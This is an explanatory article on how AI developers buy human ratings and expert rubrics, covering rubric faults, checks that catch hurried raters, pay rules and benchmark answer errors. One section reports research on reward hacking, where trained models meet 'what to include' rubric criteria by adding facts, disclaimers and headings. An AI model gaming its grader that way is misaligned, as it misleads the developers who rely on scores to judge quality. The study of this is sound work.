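Many developers now pay experts to write rubrics, which AI judges apply. According to 凤凰网, chatbots trained on raters' scores had become good at sounding clever but were too unreliable for much professional work. Software was an exception, because a program can test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write down what makes one good.

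*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor Surge AI does this. Each of its 1,000 training prompts has 10 to 40 criteria. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward depends mainly on the share of required criteria met. After a small model was trained this way, the share of criteria it met on new prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points, and it also improved on two tests from outside the project. Surge sells this kind of data, but the results are good evidence that a model learns from what rubric authors write.

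A model can also learn the mistakes of the people who write its grading criteria. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, a user who is fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish asks for help with their Spanish. Someone who considers only the request, and not the user's fluency, might write criteria that reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. Training on those criteria would teach the model to ignore context.

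A rushed rubric affects every response that a judge scores with it, whereas a rushed comparison affects only one pair. Suppose a prompt comes up ten times in training and the model writes 16 responses each time. One faulty criterion can then lead the judge to misjudge up to 160 responses, all in the same direction. One careless judgement among 160 separate comparisons would spoil less than 1% of the labels.

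For the same reason, careful work costs less with a rubric than with comparisons. If an expert on $50 an hour takes three hours to write a rubric, it costs $150, or 94 cents for each of the 160 responses scored. Doubling that time would add another $150, while doubling the time spent on 160 comparisons, at 8 minutes each and the same hourly rate, would add more than $1,000. A developer therefore has a strong reason to let rubric authors take their time, but the authors' own incentive still depends on the vendor's pay rules.

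Those rules look much like the ones for other raters. Contractors who write rubrics may earn a great deal, and those at Mercor call the pay excellent, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). But Katya, the Mercor worker whose first project ended after a few days, later joined a nearly identical one that paid $8 an hour less and required her to defeat the model as well as write the rubric in the same time. The screenwriter who lost seven projects in three months recalls, in Longreads, typing rubrics and queueing on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. If waiting in such a queue counts towards a time limit, rubric writers have a reason not to consult the reviewer.

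A rubric writer who is short of time can skip steps without the finished rubric showing it. At Surge, writers first read several model responses and restate what the user wants. They then grade a reference response by hand and check that the AI judge gives the same verdict. Next, they edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One such test showed that a ban on alliteration in a poem was too vague, because the judge had counted "his heart" as a violation. At three minutes per criterion, testing 20 criteria takes an hour. A second expert reviews each rubric and may catch a bad criterion, but a reviewer who sees only the finished list can't tell whether the writer ran the tests.

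### Mistakes in expert work

Some expert-written rubrics have serious faults. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 rubrics from two well-known tests of AI agents and found that in 10 of them, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. If a rubric for medical advice gave 1 point out of 20 for the correct dose and the rest for layout and style, an answer with a dangerous dose could still score 95%. However, five experts simulated by GPT-5.5 judged which criteria were essential, so some of the 10 mismatches could be the model's mistakes.

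Rubrics may also have a more general slant towards what a response should contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that criteria about what to include carried 90.2% of the weight in the collections it analysed. Training brought large gains on those criteria, but little or no improvement on criteria about what to avoid. A model can satisfy many of the criteria about what to include by adding facts, disclaimers and headings. The paper attributes the slant to rubric writers finding it far easier to list what a good answer needs than all the ways it could go wrong. Hurry would probably make the slant worse, since the easy criteria come to mind first, but careful writers face the same difficulty.

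A question with a single reference answer is like a rubric with one criterion. Developers test models on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found 16 whose reference answers were wrong or physically impossible. Another question, about metal fatigue, had a reference answer that assumed a limit of ten million load cycles, although a limit of one million is equally standard. A model that chose the lower limit would be marked wrong however well it reasoned. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a wider check of the same collection, also lists questions that give too little information to determine the answer.

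These faults show that expert work can mislead a judge, but the experts may not have been rushing, since even someone with unlimited time can easily get a hard physics question wrong. A trial that gave randomly chosen authors more paid time could show how much rushing contributes to the faults.

### What still depends on people

The best argument that raters' pay will become irrelevant is that AI judges replace most individual human judgements. The judges don't need to be perfect, since hurried raters aren't either. The opposing argument is that developers still need people to build and check the judges. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), experts grade examples once, and a model then applies the resulting rubric to any number of responses. The rubric is used in training only if it ranks examples in the experts' preferred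 order and its scores follow a separate set of human labels.

Random carelessness by raters does limited harm in such a check because, as with Google's ratings, the developer only needs more labels to tell which of two judges is better. But if the raters took the same shortcut, the developer could pick the judge that also takes it and spread the raters' bias to millions of scores.

AI judges don't have to inherit the effects of a bad pay scheme, because checking them takes few human reference labels. A thousand comparisons at $2 each cost $2,000. Paying ten times as much, for slower and better-qualified raters, would add $18,000, which is trivial for a large AI developer. But the judges will inherit those effects if the developer buys the labels the same way it used to buy its training data.

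Developers also still collect human ratings in bulk. Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) revealed that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. For each conversation, they summarise what the user wanted and score several versions of the reply from 1 to 7, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. The aims include less flattery and fewer emojis, both matters of taste that no program can settle. Some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

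Neither company discloses how much of its preference training relies on paid human comparisons. The size of the workforce doesn't show this either, because contractors might be supplying preference labels, writing rubrics or testing a finished model. OpenAI says on its website that people may review content to "improve model performance", which could cover all three tasks.

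## How hurried work is detected

A preference label doesn't show how much care went into it, so a vendor has to look for other evidence. It can watch the rater work, mix in questions with known answers, compare the rater's labels with someone else's, or ask the rater the same question twice. Each check adds to the vendor's costs, and a rater who knows how it works can often pass it without judging carefully.

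### Time logs and screen monitoring

A time log records how long a task stays open. It costs almost nothing, but a rater can get around it by waiting. Suppose a vendor pays $2 a comparison and rejects anything submitted in under 5 minutes. If careful work takes 8 minutes and hurried work takes 3, a hurried rater can leave each task open for two extra minutes and earn $24 an hour, compared with $15 for careful work. A minimum of 8 minutes would remove the gain in pay, but the hurried rater could spend the spare 5 minutes on another vendor's tasks, and careful raters who read quickly would have to sit idle.

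Records of what raters do during a task are more useful. A scrolling log, for instance, can show that someone never reached the end of a response, though not whether someone who did was reading. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a research survey, describes software that uses such traces to predict errors and cheating. It cites a study by Kazai and Zitouni in which accuracy almost doubled on some tasks once the researchers had "gold behavior data", records of how trusted workers do the job. A vendor would have to collect these records for each kind of task. It might also misjudge careful raters with unusual habits, such as pasting long responses into a word processor to read them.

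Screen monitoring costs more because somebody has to look at the screenshots. If that takes ten minutes a week for each rater, checking 1,000 raters takes 167 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. Screenshots can reveal that a rater is watching films or has a chatbot open, but not that a rater is using a chatbot on a phone. Monitoring may also put off raters who have other options. Moneywise reports that some of Mercor's contractors complain of intrusive surveillance and of being "treated like cattle".

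### Gold questions

A gold question tests whether a rater gives a known answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the answer should be nearly certain and the question should look like the rest of the work. An instruction such as "Please select the first option" has a certain answer, but raters can easily spot it.

To find better questions, the researchers had a reward model predict which response in each pair people would prefer, then chose the pairs where it was most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the most confident tenth of its predictions matched the human label more than 90% of the time. They suggest that experts then check the selected pairs.

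One study tested two kinds of gold question, instructions and questions chosen by a reward model, on 90 raters recruited through Prolific. Raters who got every gold question right were more accurate on the other comparisons than raters who missed at least one. This gap was wider for the questions chosen by the reward model, so these less obvious questions were better at identifying good raters. The size of the difference is uncertain because the 90 raters were divided among several groups.

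The number of gold questions a vendor needs depends on how small a lapse it wants to catch. Suppose a careful rater gets 98% of them right. A rater with an effort share of 0.8, who flips a coin on one task in five, gets about 88% right. To pass 95% of careful raters and catch 95% of raters who flip a coin this often, the vendor needs about 65 gold questions and should allow up to three mistakes. This fits the advice of Liu, Cai and colleagues to use between a few tens and a hundred.

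Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that sets the number of questions at the square root of the number of labels a rater provides, or about 32 for 1,000 labels. If raters were allowed one mistake on 32 questions, about 13% of the careful raters would fail and 10% of the others would pass.

At $2 a comparison, 65 gold questions cost the vendor $130 for each rater, plus the cost of preparing them, and produce no new labels. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), which describes a toolkit for collecting crowd workers' judgements of dialogue systems, notes the same drawback of gold questions and repeated items, though it says both improve quality.

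Careless raters can pass if they learn to recognise the gold questions, which is easier when the vendor has few of them. Suppose two raters each see 32 gold questions drawn at random from a pool of 50. About 20 will appear on both lists. If each ordinary task goes to only one rater, the two can identify those 20 by comparing their tasks. With a pool of 1,000, they would share only about one. A program can enlarge the pool cheaply, for example by inserting a false date into one copy of a good response.

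Raters may not even need to recognise gold questions to pass them. Gold questions need clear answers, so a rater can often get them right by skimming, and then guess whenever a pair looks close. This makes gold questions better at catching people who click blindly than people who read too little. The Prolific raters who overlooked many factual errors in confident responses still noticed an irrelevant response over 97% of the time.

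A shortcut can also pass if the gold questions happen to favour it. Singhal and colleagues found that when a reward model was most confident, the longer answer had usually been preferred. If a vendor picks its gold questions with such a model, and the longer response is correct in 90% of them, a rater who always chooses the longer response scores 90%. A careful rater who judges four in five correctly scores only 80%. The vendor can prevent this by making the shorter response correct in half of the questions, which cuts the shortcut's score to 50%. Balancing the questions in this way works for any shortcut that the vendor thinks to test for.

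### Agreement with colleagues and experts

Comparing raters with one another doesn't require known answers, but the vendor must buy at least two labels for some pairs. Raters can pass this check by choosing what their colleagues are likely to choose. In the earlier example of two equally good responses, 59% of the labels favoured the longer one. A rater who always picks the longer response agrees with a random colleague 59% of the time, while a careful rater, who picks each response equally often, agrees 50% of the time. Disagreement can also come from careful work, as when only one rater notices a wrong dose.

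A vendor can instead ask an expert to judge a sample of each rater's comparisons again. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the effort share, calculated how well an ideal audit could work. An audit can make two kinds of mistake, failing a careful rater or passing a careless one. They prove that the two error rates must add up to at least:

½ × exp(−n × D)

Here n is the number of labels inspected, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the label distributions of careless and careful raters. D is small when the responses are close in quality, because careful raters then disagree with one another almost as often as raters who choose at random.

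Suppose the vendor wants to tell an effort share of 1 from one of 0.8, with error rates that add up to 10%. If 99% of careful raters would prefer the same response in each pair, the formula gives a minimum of 10 labels. The minimum rises to 55 if 90% would, and to about 1,940 if only 60% would.

Liu and colleagues found that even an ideal audit needed roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater on three of four real preference datasets. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. These figures are optimistic because they assume the auditor knows what share of careful raters would prefer each response. Where the researchers lacked the original preference rates, they used estimates from preference models.

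A real expert just picks a response, and the vendor counts how often the rater picked the same one. The chance that they agree is:

(1 + cη) / 2

In this formula, c measures how closely a careful rater's choices match the expert's. It is 1 if they always make the same choice and 0 if their choices are unrelated. When c is 0.3, a careful rater agrees with the expert 65% of the time, and a rater with an η of 0.8 agrees 62% of the time. To tell these two raters apart with a 5% chance of error each way, the expert must judge nearly 2,800 comparisons. The ideal audit needs fewer because it gives more weight to disagreements about obvious pairs.

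A full-time rater who spends 8 minutes on each comparison completes 300 a week, so the expert would have to redo more than nine weeks of work. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If an expert agreed with careful raters that often, c would be about 0.45 and the audit would need about 1,100 comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that can afford this many expert judgements could have the experts label the data instead, and would then have to work out how to assess the experts.

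Small audits can still catch extreme cases. Suppose the expert checks 50 comparisons and a rater must match the expert on at least 30 to pass. In the example with c at 0.3, about 80% of careful raters would pass, compared with about 10% of raters who flip a coin every time. However, about two-thirds of raters who flip a coin on one task in five would also pass.

### Repeated items

Liu and colleagues suggest showing raters some of the same pairs twice and checking whether they make the same choice, which avoids the problem of differing tastes. The chance that the two answers agree is:

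½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

The variable δ measures how inconsistent a careful rater is. If δ is 0.1, a careful rater gives the same answer 95% of the time, and a rater with an η of 0.8 does so 86% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% chance of error each way takes about 107 repeats.

The table compares the three worked examples. It assumes $2 for each gold question or repeat, and an expert who earns $50 an hour and spends 8 minutes on each comparison.

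| Check | Careful rater's score | Score with an η of 0.8 | Comparisons needed | Cost per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 98% | 88% | 65 | $130, plus preparation |
| Repeated items | 95% | 86% | 107 | $214 |
| Agreement with an expert | 65% | 62% | 2,785 | About $18,600 |

Repeated comparisons are inexpensive, but collecting them takes time. If one comparison in ten is a repeat, a full-time rater needs about three and a half weeks to complete 107 repeats, and many projects end sooner. The vendor also has to space the repeats out so that raters don't remember their earlier answers.

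The formula assumes that a rater who judged a pair carefully the first time will do so again. If raters instead decide each time whether to be careful, carelessness on either occasion can make the two judgments differ, and about 40 repeats are enough.

A more serious difficulty is that the vendor doesn't know δ. A rater with an η of 0.8 and a δ of 0.1 repeats 86% of their answers, but so does a perfectly careful rater with a δ of 0.28. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart, out of 100, to about 20% of near-identical items in the PRISM dataset. For similar prompts in PluriHarms, the figure was 36%. These results don't give a value for δ, because the raters were scoring responses rather than choosing between two, but they are a reason to doubt that δ is always small.

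Repeating items also fails to catch raters who use a consistent shortcut. A rater who always picks the longer response gives the same answer every time and scores 100%, five points more than the careful rater. Swapping the positions of the two responses exposes someone who always clicks on the left, but not someone who judges by length. A rater who copies a chatbot would also pass if the chatbot always gives the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Two raters can both be perfectly consistent while judging different things, if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. They suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether different groups interpret the same item differently.

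### Harm labels that flipped

Removing inconsistent raters can change what a model learns about harm from a dataset. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed such raters from PluriHarms, 18.6% of the majority verdicts flipped. That result is for small numbers of raters per prompt, which the researchers describe as typical of preference training.

The filter also raised the average harm score, because less consistent raters tended to give lower scores (a correlation of −0.65). In an extreme case, one rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. A hurried reader could easily make that mistake, but so could someone confused by the technical wording.

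The flipped labels may not have been corrections, because there were no right answers to check them against. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model. A rater who marks almost everything as very harmful would look consistent and could pass the filter, so part of the rise in harm scores may come from keeping such raters. The study also did not vary raters' pay or time, so it can't show how much of the inconsistency came from hurry.

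A vendor probably couldn't avoid the problem by choosing different raters at the start, because the researchers found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency.

### Reviewers' incentives

Reviewers rate other people's work and can have the same reasons to hurry as other raters. Little public information exists about how AI vendors pay reviewers, so this claim is based on incentives rather than evidence of their behaviour.

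Suppose a vendor pays reviewers $1 for each comparison they check. Reading both responses properly takes about 8 minutes, so a careful reviewer earns $7.50 an hour. A reviewer who approves each comparison after a one-minute glance earns $60 an hour. Rejecting a comparison may require a written explanation and lead to an argument with the rater, so approving it is usually quicker.

A reviewer who approves everything can also look accurate. If 90% of the labels are good, that reviewer is right 90% of the time, and a supervisor who rechecks 20 of the decisions has a 12% chance of seeing no bad labels. The vendor could catch the reviewer more reliably by planting labels it knows are wrong, as gold questions for reviewers. But if the planted mistakes are obvious, a reviewer who skims will find them too.

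Scoring raters by their agreement with reviewers gives them a reason to guess the reviewer's choice. If a hurried reviewer prefers the longer of two equally good responses 80% of the time, a rater who always chooses the longer one agrees with that reviewer 80% of the time. A careful rater, who chooses the longer one half the time, agrees only half the time. After a few rejections, the careful rater may learn to choose by length too.

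A vendor could add a second layer of reviewers to check the first, but the second layer would need checking too. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) proposes a scheme that uses a single category of workers instead. The scheme applies only to tasks with objective answers, such as checking whether a quoted date is correct, and not to choosing between two poems. The paper also warns that workers may collude to collect rewards without doing the work.

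### Five minutes for a very hard question

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare public view of reviewers' instructions. It describes a set of 2,500 questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI assembled to test models, not to train them, so errors in the set distort measurements of what models can do. Contributors competed for prizes of $500 or $5,000 and co-authorship of the paper. Human reviewers with graduate degrees received about 13,000 questions that several leading models had failed to answer correctly.

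According to the instructions, a review would take an estimated 3 to 5 minutes on average. Reviewers were to check whether the answer made sense, but didn't have to verify the full solution if this would take more than five minutes. Two four-minute reviews of every question would take about 1,700 hours in total. Spending an hour on each question would take 13,000 hours, or 2,500 hours if only the final 2,500 questions were checked that thoroughly.

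The organisers tested questions on models before sending them to reviewers, which made careful review more important. A question with a wrong reference answer is likely to defeat every model, because a model that answers correctly gets marked wrong. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts to submit questions, and 13,000 questions reached reviewers. If 5% of 70,000 had wrong reference answers and all of those passed the model test, they would make up 27% of the questions that reached reviewers.

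In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used an AI system to search the scientific literature and had independent experts assess the results. According to Ríos (2025), published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reports that FutureHouse blamed the review process, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. Ríos describes five minutes as a limit on reviewers' time, but the published instructions only said that they didn't have to do longer checks.

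Phan and colleagues found lower rates in their own audit. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the public set. For a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18% when several experts reviewed each question and its author could reply. It rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if a single expert's objection was enough to count a question. Some objections disappeared when another reviewer found a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper.

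A later check of the whole collection, *HLE-Verified*, accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Nearly three-quarters of the questions were therefore revised or left uncertain, though some faults were in the wording or the explanation rather than the answer. Where the original question or answer was wrong, correcting it raised models' average accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points.

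These audits show that qualified people missed many faults in short reviews. They don't show how many of those faults longer reviews would have caught, since nobody gave a random half of the reviewers more time. The case is also weak evidence about pay, because the reviewers' instructions allowed them to stop early.

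## Paying for accuracy

A vendor can tie raters' pay to how well their work does on its checks, so that careful work earns more than hurried work. The vendor has to decide which check to base the score on and how to convert that noisy score into pay. If raters can pass the check by taking a shortcut, the vendor will pay them for taking it.

### A pass mark or a payment for each point

Liu and colleagues also studied how a company should pay for careful work. In their model, the company announces a pay rule and the rater then chooses the effort share η, weighing the money against the effort. The company sees only the results of n checks, such as repeated items, and the rater passes each one with probability (1 + cη) / 2, where c measures how informative the check is. The rater dislikes uncertain pay. The company can offer a fixed bonus for passing a set number of checks, or pay that rises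 steadily with the number passed.

A full-time rater might judge 300 comparisons a week, spend 8 minutes on a careful judgement or 3 on a guess, and value time at $15 an hour. Judging everything carefully takes 40 hours and guessing takes 15, so the extra 25 hours cost the rater $375 a week. Thirty of the comparisons are repeats. With c at 0.9, a careful rater gives the same answer as before on 95% of them, and a rater who guesses does so on 50%.

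The vendor might raise pay steadily with accuracy, offering $150 a week for a score of 50% and $10 for each percentage point above that. The careful rater earns $600 on average, or $15 an hour, and the guesser earns $150, or $10 an hour. If the vendor paid less than $8.33 a point, guessing would be the better choice.

With a pass mark, the vendor might offer $225 a week plus a $400 bonus for at least 26 matches out of 30. A fully careful rater gets the bonus 98% of the time, and a guesser almost never does. But a rater who is careful on 97% of tasks still gets it 96% of the time, and the effort saved is worth slightly more to the rater than the expected loss in bonus pay.

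Liu and colleagues compare each rule with an ideal in which the company observes η perfectly. As the number of checks grows, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to:

bonus for a pass mark: 1 / √(n log n)

steadily rising pay: 1 / n

Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss by about 56% with a pass mark and by 75% with steadily rising pay. The paper also proves that no other pay rule can shrink the loss faster than 1/n. A pass mark could still do better when checks are few, because these rates don't show how large the loss is to begin with.

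The loss comes from luck. With 30 repeats, chance typically moves the careful rater's score by about 4 points, or $40 a week, and the vendor must pay extra to make up for the uncertainty. More checks average the luck away. (If the rater didn't mind uncertainty, steadily rising pay could match the ideal with any number of checks.)

Better measurement improves a pass mark's results more slowly because raters respond by easing off. If the vendor judged ten weeks' work at once and required 260 matches out of 300, with ten times the bonus, the rater's best choice would be to judge only about 90% of tasks carefully. The vendor could raise the pass mark, but the rater would again aim just above it, with some risk of missing the bonus through bad luck.

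Liu, Cai and colleagues point out in their paper on gold questions that a pass mark has the advantage of giving the company clearer control over the rater's effort. When pay rises steadily with accuracy, the result depends on how hard each rater finds it to be careful, which the vendor may not know.

The quality of the check matters under either rule. Suppose the vendor replaces the repeats with comparisons against an expert, and c falls to 0.3. A careful rater now scores 65%, only 15 points above a guesser, so the vendor has to pay $30 a point to give the same incentive. With 30 checks, luck would typically move the careful rater's pay by about $260 a week. The vendor would need roughly 43 times as many checks to make that pay as steady as before. In simulations based on four preference datasets, Liu and colleagues found that paying for consistency on repeats generally came closer to the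 ideal than paying for agreement with an expert, especially when most responses were close in quality.

However, their model assumes that careless raters guess. A rater who instead always picks the longer response scores 100% on repeats. Under the $10 rule, that rater would collect $650 for perhaps 15 hours' work, or about $43 an hour, compared with $15 for the careful rater.

### Bonuses on gold questions

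Gold questions can stop a rater who relies on a shortcut from collecting the bonus, as long as the vendor has balanced the questions so that the shortcut doesn't reliably give the right answer. The questions also need near-certain answers, or the bonus will depend on taste or luck.

Liu, Cai and colleagues paid such a bonus in their Prolific experiment. Each rater judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Raters who got both gold questions right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The researchers announced the bonus in the task description and said there that the check would look similar to the other questions. Half the raters saw gold questions that a reward model had selected, and the other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to pick a particular response.

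| Gold questions | Accuracy of raters who got both right | Accuracy of raters who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by a reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The accuracy figures cover the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers. They don't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because the researchers offered it to every rater. The incentive was also weak because there were only two questions. Someone who clicked at random would get both right a quarter of the time and would earn an average of 75% of the maximum pay.

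A vendor can also tell raters straight away whether they got a gold question right. Hettiachchi and colleagues call this "visible gold". They tested five remedies on Mechanical Turk workers who drew boxes around faces in photographs, and only visible gold improved quality. The other four were paying more for photographs with more faces, paying bonuses after the task, splitting the work into smaller tasks, and having workers improve on one another's answers.

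The researchers then tried different versions and found that testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards sustained quality better than doing only one. The best version varied the testing and attached warnings and bonuses to the results. It raised the accuracy of the boxes by 7.5% over work without visible gold. Money may have helped, but workers also learned from the feedback what a good box looked like, which they can't learn from a bonus paid after the task.

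Visible gold is harder to apply to preferences. A worker can learn to find the edges of a face, but feedback on a choice between two poems would partly teach raters the vendor's taste. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite research in which the examples chosen for training biased workers' later answers. Visible gold is safer for parts of the job that have right answers, such as noticing a false date.

### Paying raters for how well their answers fit

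Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers fit other raters' answers, so the vendor doesn't need to know the right answers. The simplest version pays for every match, which encourages raters to guess what most people will say. Chen, Feng and Yu designed a less obvious payment rule for comparisons in *Carrot and Stick* (2024).

Say Mia compares poems A and B, Tom compares C and B, and Zoe compares C and A. Tom's and Zoe's answers can together imply an order for A and B. Mia gains points if her answer fits that order and loses points if it contradicts it.

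| Tom prefers | Zoe prefers | Mia's points if she picks A | Mia's points if she picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | A over C | +2 | −2 |
| B over C | C over A | −2 | +2 |
| C over B | C over A | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | A over C | 0 | 0 |

If Mia prefers A to B, she should expect other people to prefer A too. Suppose that, given her view, a third poem has a 60% chance of beating B and a 40% chance of beating A. She then expects 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 points for picking A and −0.4 for picking B. If she flipped a coin instead, she would earn nothing on average. Over 300 comparisons, honest and careful answers would earn her about 120 points, give or take 25. In the earlier example, where full care costs $375 a week, each point would need to be worth a little more than $3.

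Chen, Feng and Yu prove that a rater earns the most by answering honestly if the other raters are honest. If everyone answers at random, their expected pay is zero. The researchers tested the rule on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. With the real rankings, over 75% of people would have received positive pay, compared with about half when random answers replaced them. The data suited the theory because the researchers had chosen people of similar age, sex and background who had taken more than 300 seconds over the ranking.

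The rule may require a vendor to buy up to six times as many comparisons, so that every pair is linked with others in the required way. The proof also doesn't account for the effort that rating takes, and it assumes that raters have similar tastes. Chen, Feng and Yu consider the assumption of similar tastes reasonable for the quality of AI responses, but not for political opinions.

A newer method suits raters who rank several responses at once, as the InstructGPT raters did. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing two raters' rankings and paying them for each pair of responses that both put in the same order. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, so two raters who disagree on one pair are paid for the other five. The paper proves that honest ranking gives raters the best chance of reaching any given level of pay, so it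 is the best choice even for someone who dislikes risk. The result allows for raters who differ in accuracy. Its main assumption is that, on every pair, an honest rater is more likely to agree with a colleague than to disagree.

### How a shared shortcut can still pay

Under peer prediction, a rater's score depends on what the other raters do. If Tom, Zoe and Mia all pick the longer poem, their answers are always consistent. When A is longer than B, Mia earns 2 points if C falls between them in length, which has a one in three chance of happening, and zero otherwise. She averages 0.67 points, more than the 0.4 she would earn if all three judged carefully, and never loses any. If she alone judged carefully, and length were unrelated to quality, she would average zero.

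The shortcut can spread even if only some raters use it at first. If a share f of the other raters judge by length and the rest judge carefully, a rater earns 0.67f points by judging by length and 0.4 × (1 − f) by judging carefully. Judging by length earns more once f exceeds about 38%, and the threshold is lower if the rater values the time saved.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that this weakness is general. Its main example is students who grade one another's essays and can see length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. A rule that uses only the students' reports can't show whether their grades agree because they judged the essays carefully or because they relied on the same surface features, so no such rule can guarantee that the group as a whole is rewarded most for grading honestly.

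They recommend comparing some reports with those of a trusted evaluator and paying a flat amount for the rest. This makes care worthwhile if:

chance of a check × extra reward for careful work when checked > cost of care

If raters are paid only on spot checks, what other raters do no longer matters. This needs no more trusted evaluations than combining spot checks with any of the peer-prediction rules studied, because the combination must also overcome the reward for coordinating on an easy cue. But this result assumes that rewards are free, as grades are. Suppose a vendor checks one comparison in ten against an expert who agrees with careful raters 73% of the time and with raters who just pick the longer response 50% of the time. The vendor then has to pay about $54 per match to cover $1.25 worth of extra care per comparison. It would have to lower the flat pay to compensate, and careful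 raters would bear a lot of risk.

Experiments with peer prediction have had mixed results. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite three studies in which people answered honestly. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers could see what each combination of answers would pay, and they soon coordinated on dishonest answers that paid more. People who weren't rewarded for honesty told the truth more often. Telling the truth took no effort in that game, so the result doesn't show whether unrewarded raters would read two long responses carefully.

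### Hourly pay and close contact at OpenAI

OpenAI changed its approach after raters in its 2019 project rewarded copying. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), it paid raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed. The researchers trained raters on a shared set of summaries, sometimes telling them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They also held office hours, answered questions in a chat room and discussed disagreements on video calls. Raters had to write down what they took each summary to mean before reading the original post, which made skimming harder.

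In the 2020 project, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons and an estimated 73% across the training data. The 2019 raters agreed less often, but they chose among four summaries instead of two. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect agreement scores 100%, the 2019 raters scored 17% or 28%, depending on which part of that paper is right, and the 2020 raters scored 54% and 46%. The researchers' agreement with one another scored about 46% in both projects, so the improvement probably came from the raters rather than from easier comparisons.

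Hourly pay may not have caused the improvement. OpenAI also changed the training, the feedback and the software, collected labels in large batches, and fired the raters who performed worst. The 2019 paper doesn't say how its raters were paid, so pay may not have changed. The hourly wage also left some pressure to work quickly, since new raters had to meet minimums for both speed and agreement.

OpenAI also paid raters by the hour for WebGPT, a model that searched the web to answer questions. Comparing two answers took about 10 minutes on average, so the project's roughly 21,500 comparisons would have taken about 3,600 hours. OpenAI asked raters to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, though most steps in this process were optional in nine out of ten comparisons. Raters agreed with researchers 74% of the time, and most of those surveyed enjoyed the work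 and thought the pay was fair.

Hourly pay didn't remove the preference for length. WebGPT's raters still chose the longer answer slightly more often. In the 2020 summarisation project, length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over a model trained only on human-written summaries. The raters may have valued the extra information, but a developer can't assume that unhurried raters are indifferent to length.

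### Whether rewards spoil motivation

Santy and colleagues argued in 2025 that external rewards can crowd out intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task well for its own sake. A rater who cared whether a medical answer was safe might care only about the score once each point is worth $10. The results of the 2014 peer-prediction game fit this idea, since people were more honest without a reward for honesty. But the reward in that game favoured coordinated lies, so the workers may just have lied to earn more.

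Other evidence is less favourable to the argument. In the planet experiment, unpaid volunteers found slightly more planets than hourly workers but were less precise. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite several studies in which payment improved results on tasks where effort matters. In one of them, payment improved the work of moderately engaged workers but had little effect on very engaged or very unengaged ones. A bonus might therefore do little to improve the work of a vendor's most conscientious raters, but it might not harm that work either.

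Motivation is also a weak substitute for pay when people depend on the job for their income. A conscientious rater who loses $10 an hour by being careful may eventually stop being careful or quit. Hourly pay with regular feedback avoids that penalty without paying for each answer separately, though nobody appears to have tested it against a quality bonus with AI raters.

### More labels or better ones

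Careful labels cost more, so a developer could buy more hurried ones instead. The table shows what $10,000 buys, assuming, as before, that a careful label takes 8 minutes and a guess takes 3. It leaves out the cost of reviewers and the vendor's fee. The last column uses the earlier rule for close comparisons, which counts each label as η² of a careful one.

| Pay and behaviour | Price of a label | Labels | Equivalent careful labels |
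|---|---|---|---|
| $2 a comparison, guessing on 30% | $2.00 | 5,000 | 2,450 |
| $25 an hour, always careful | $3.33 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
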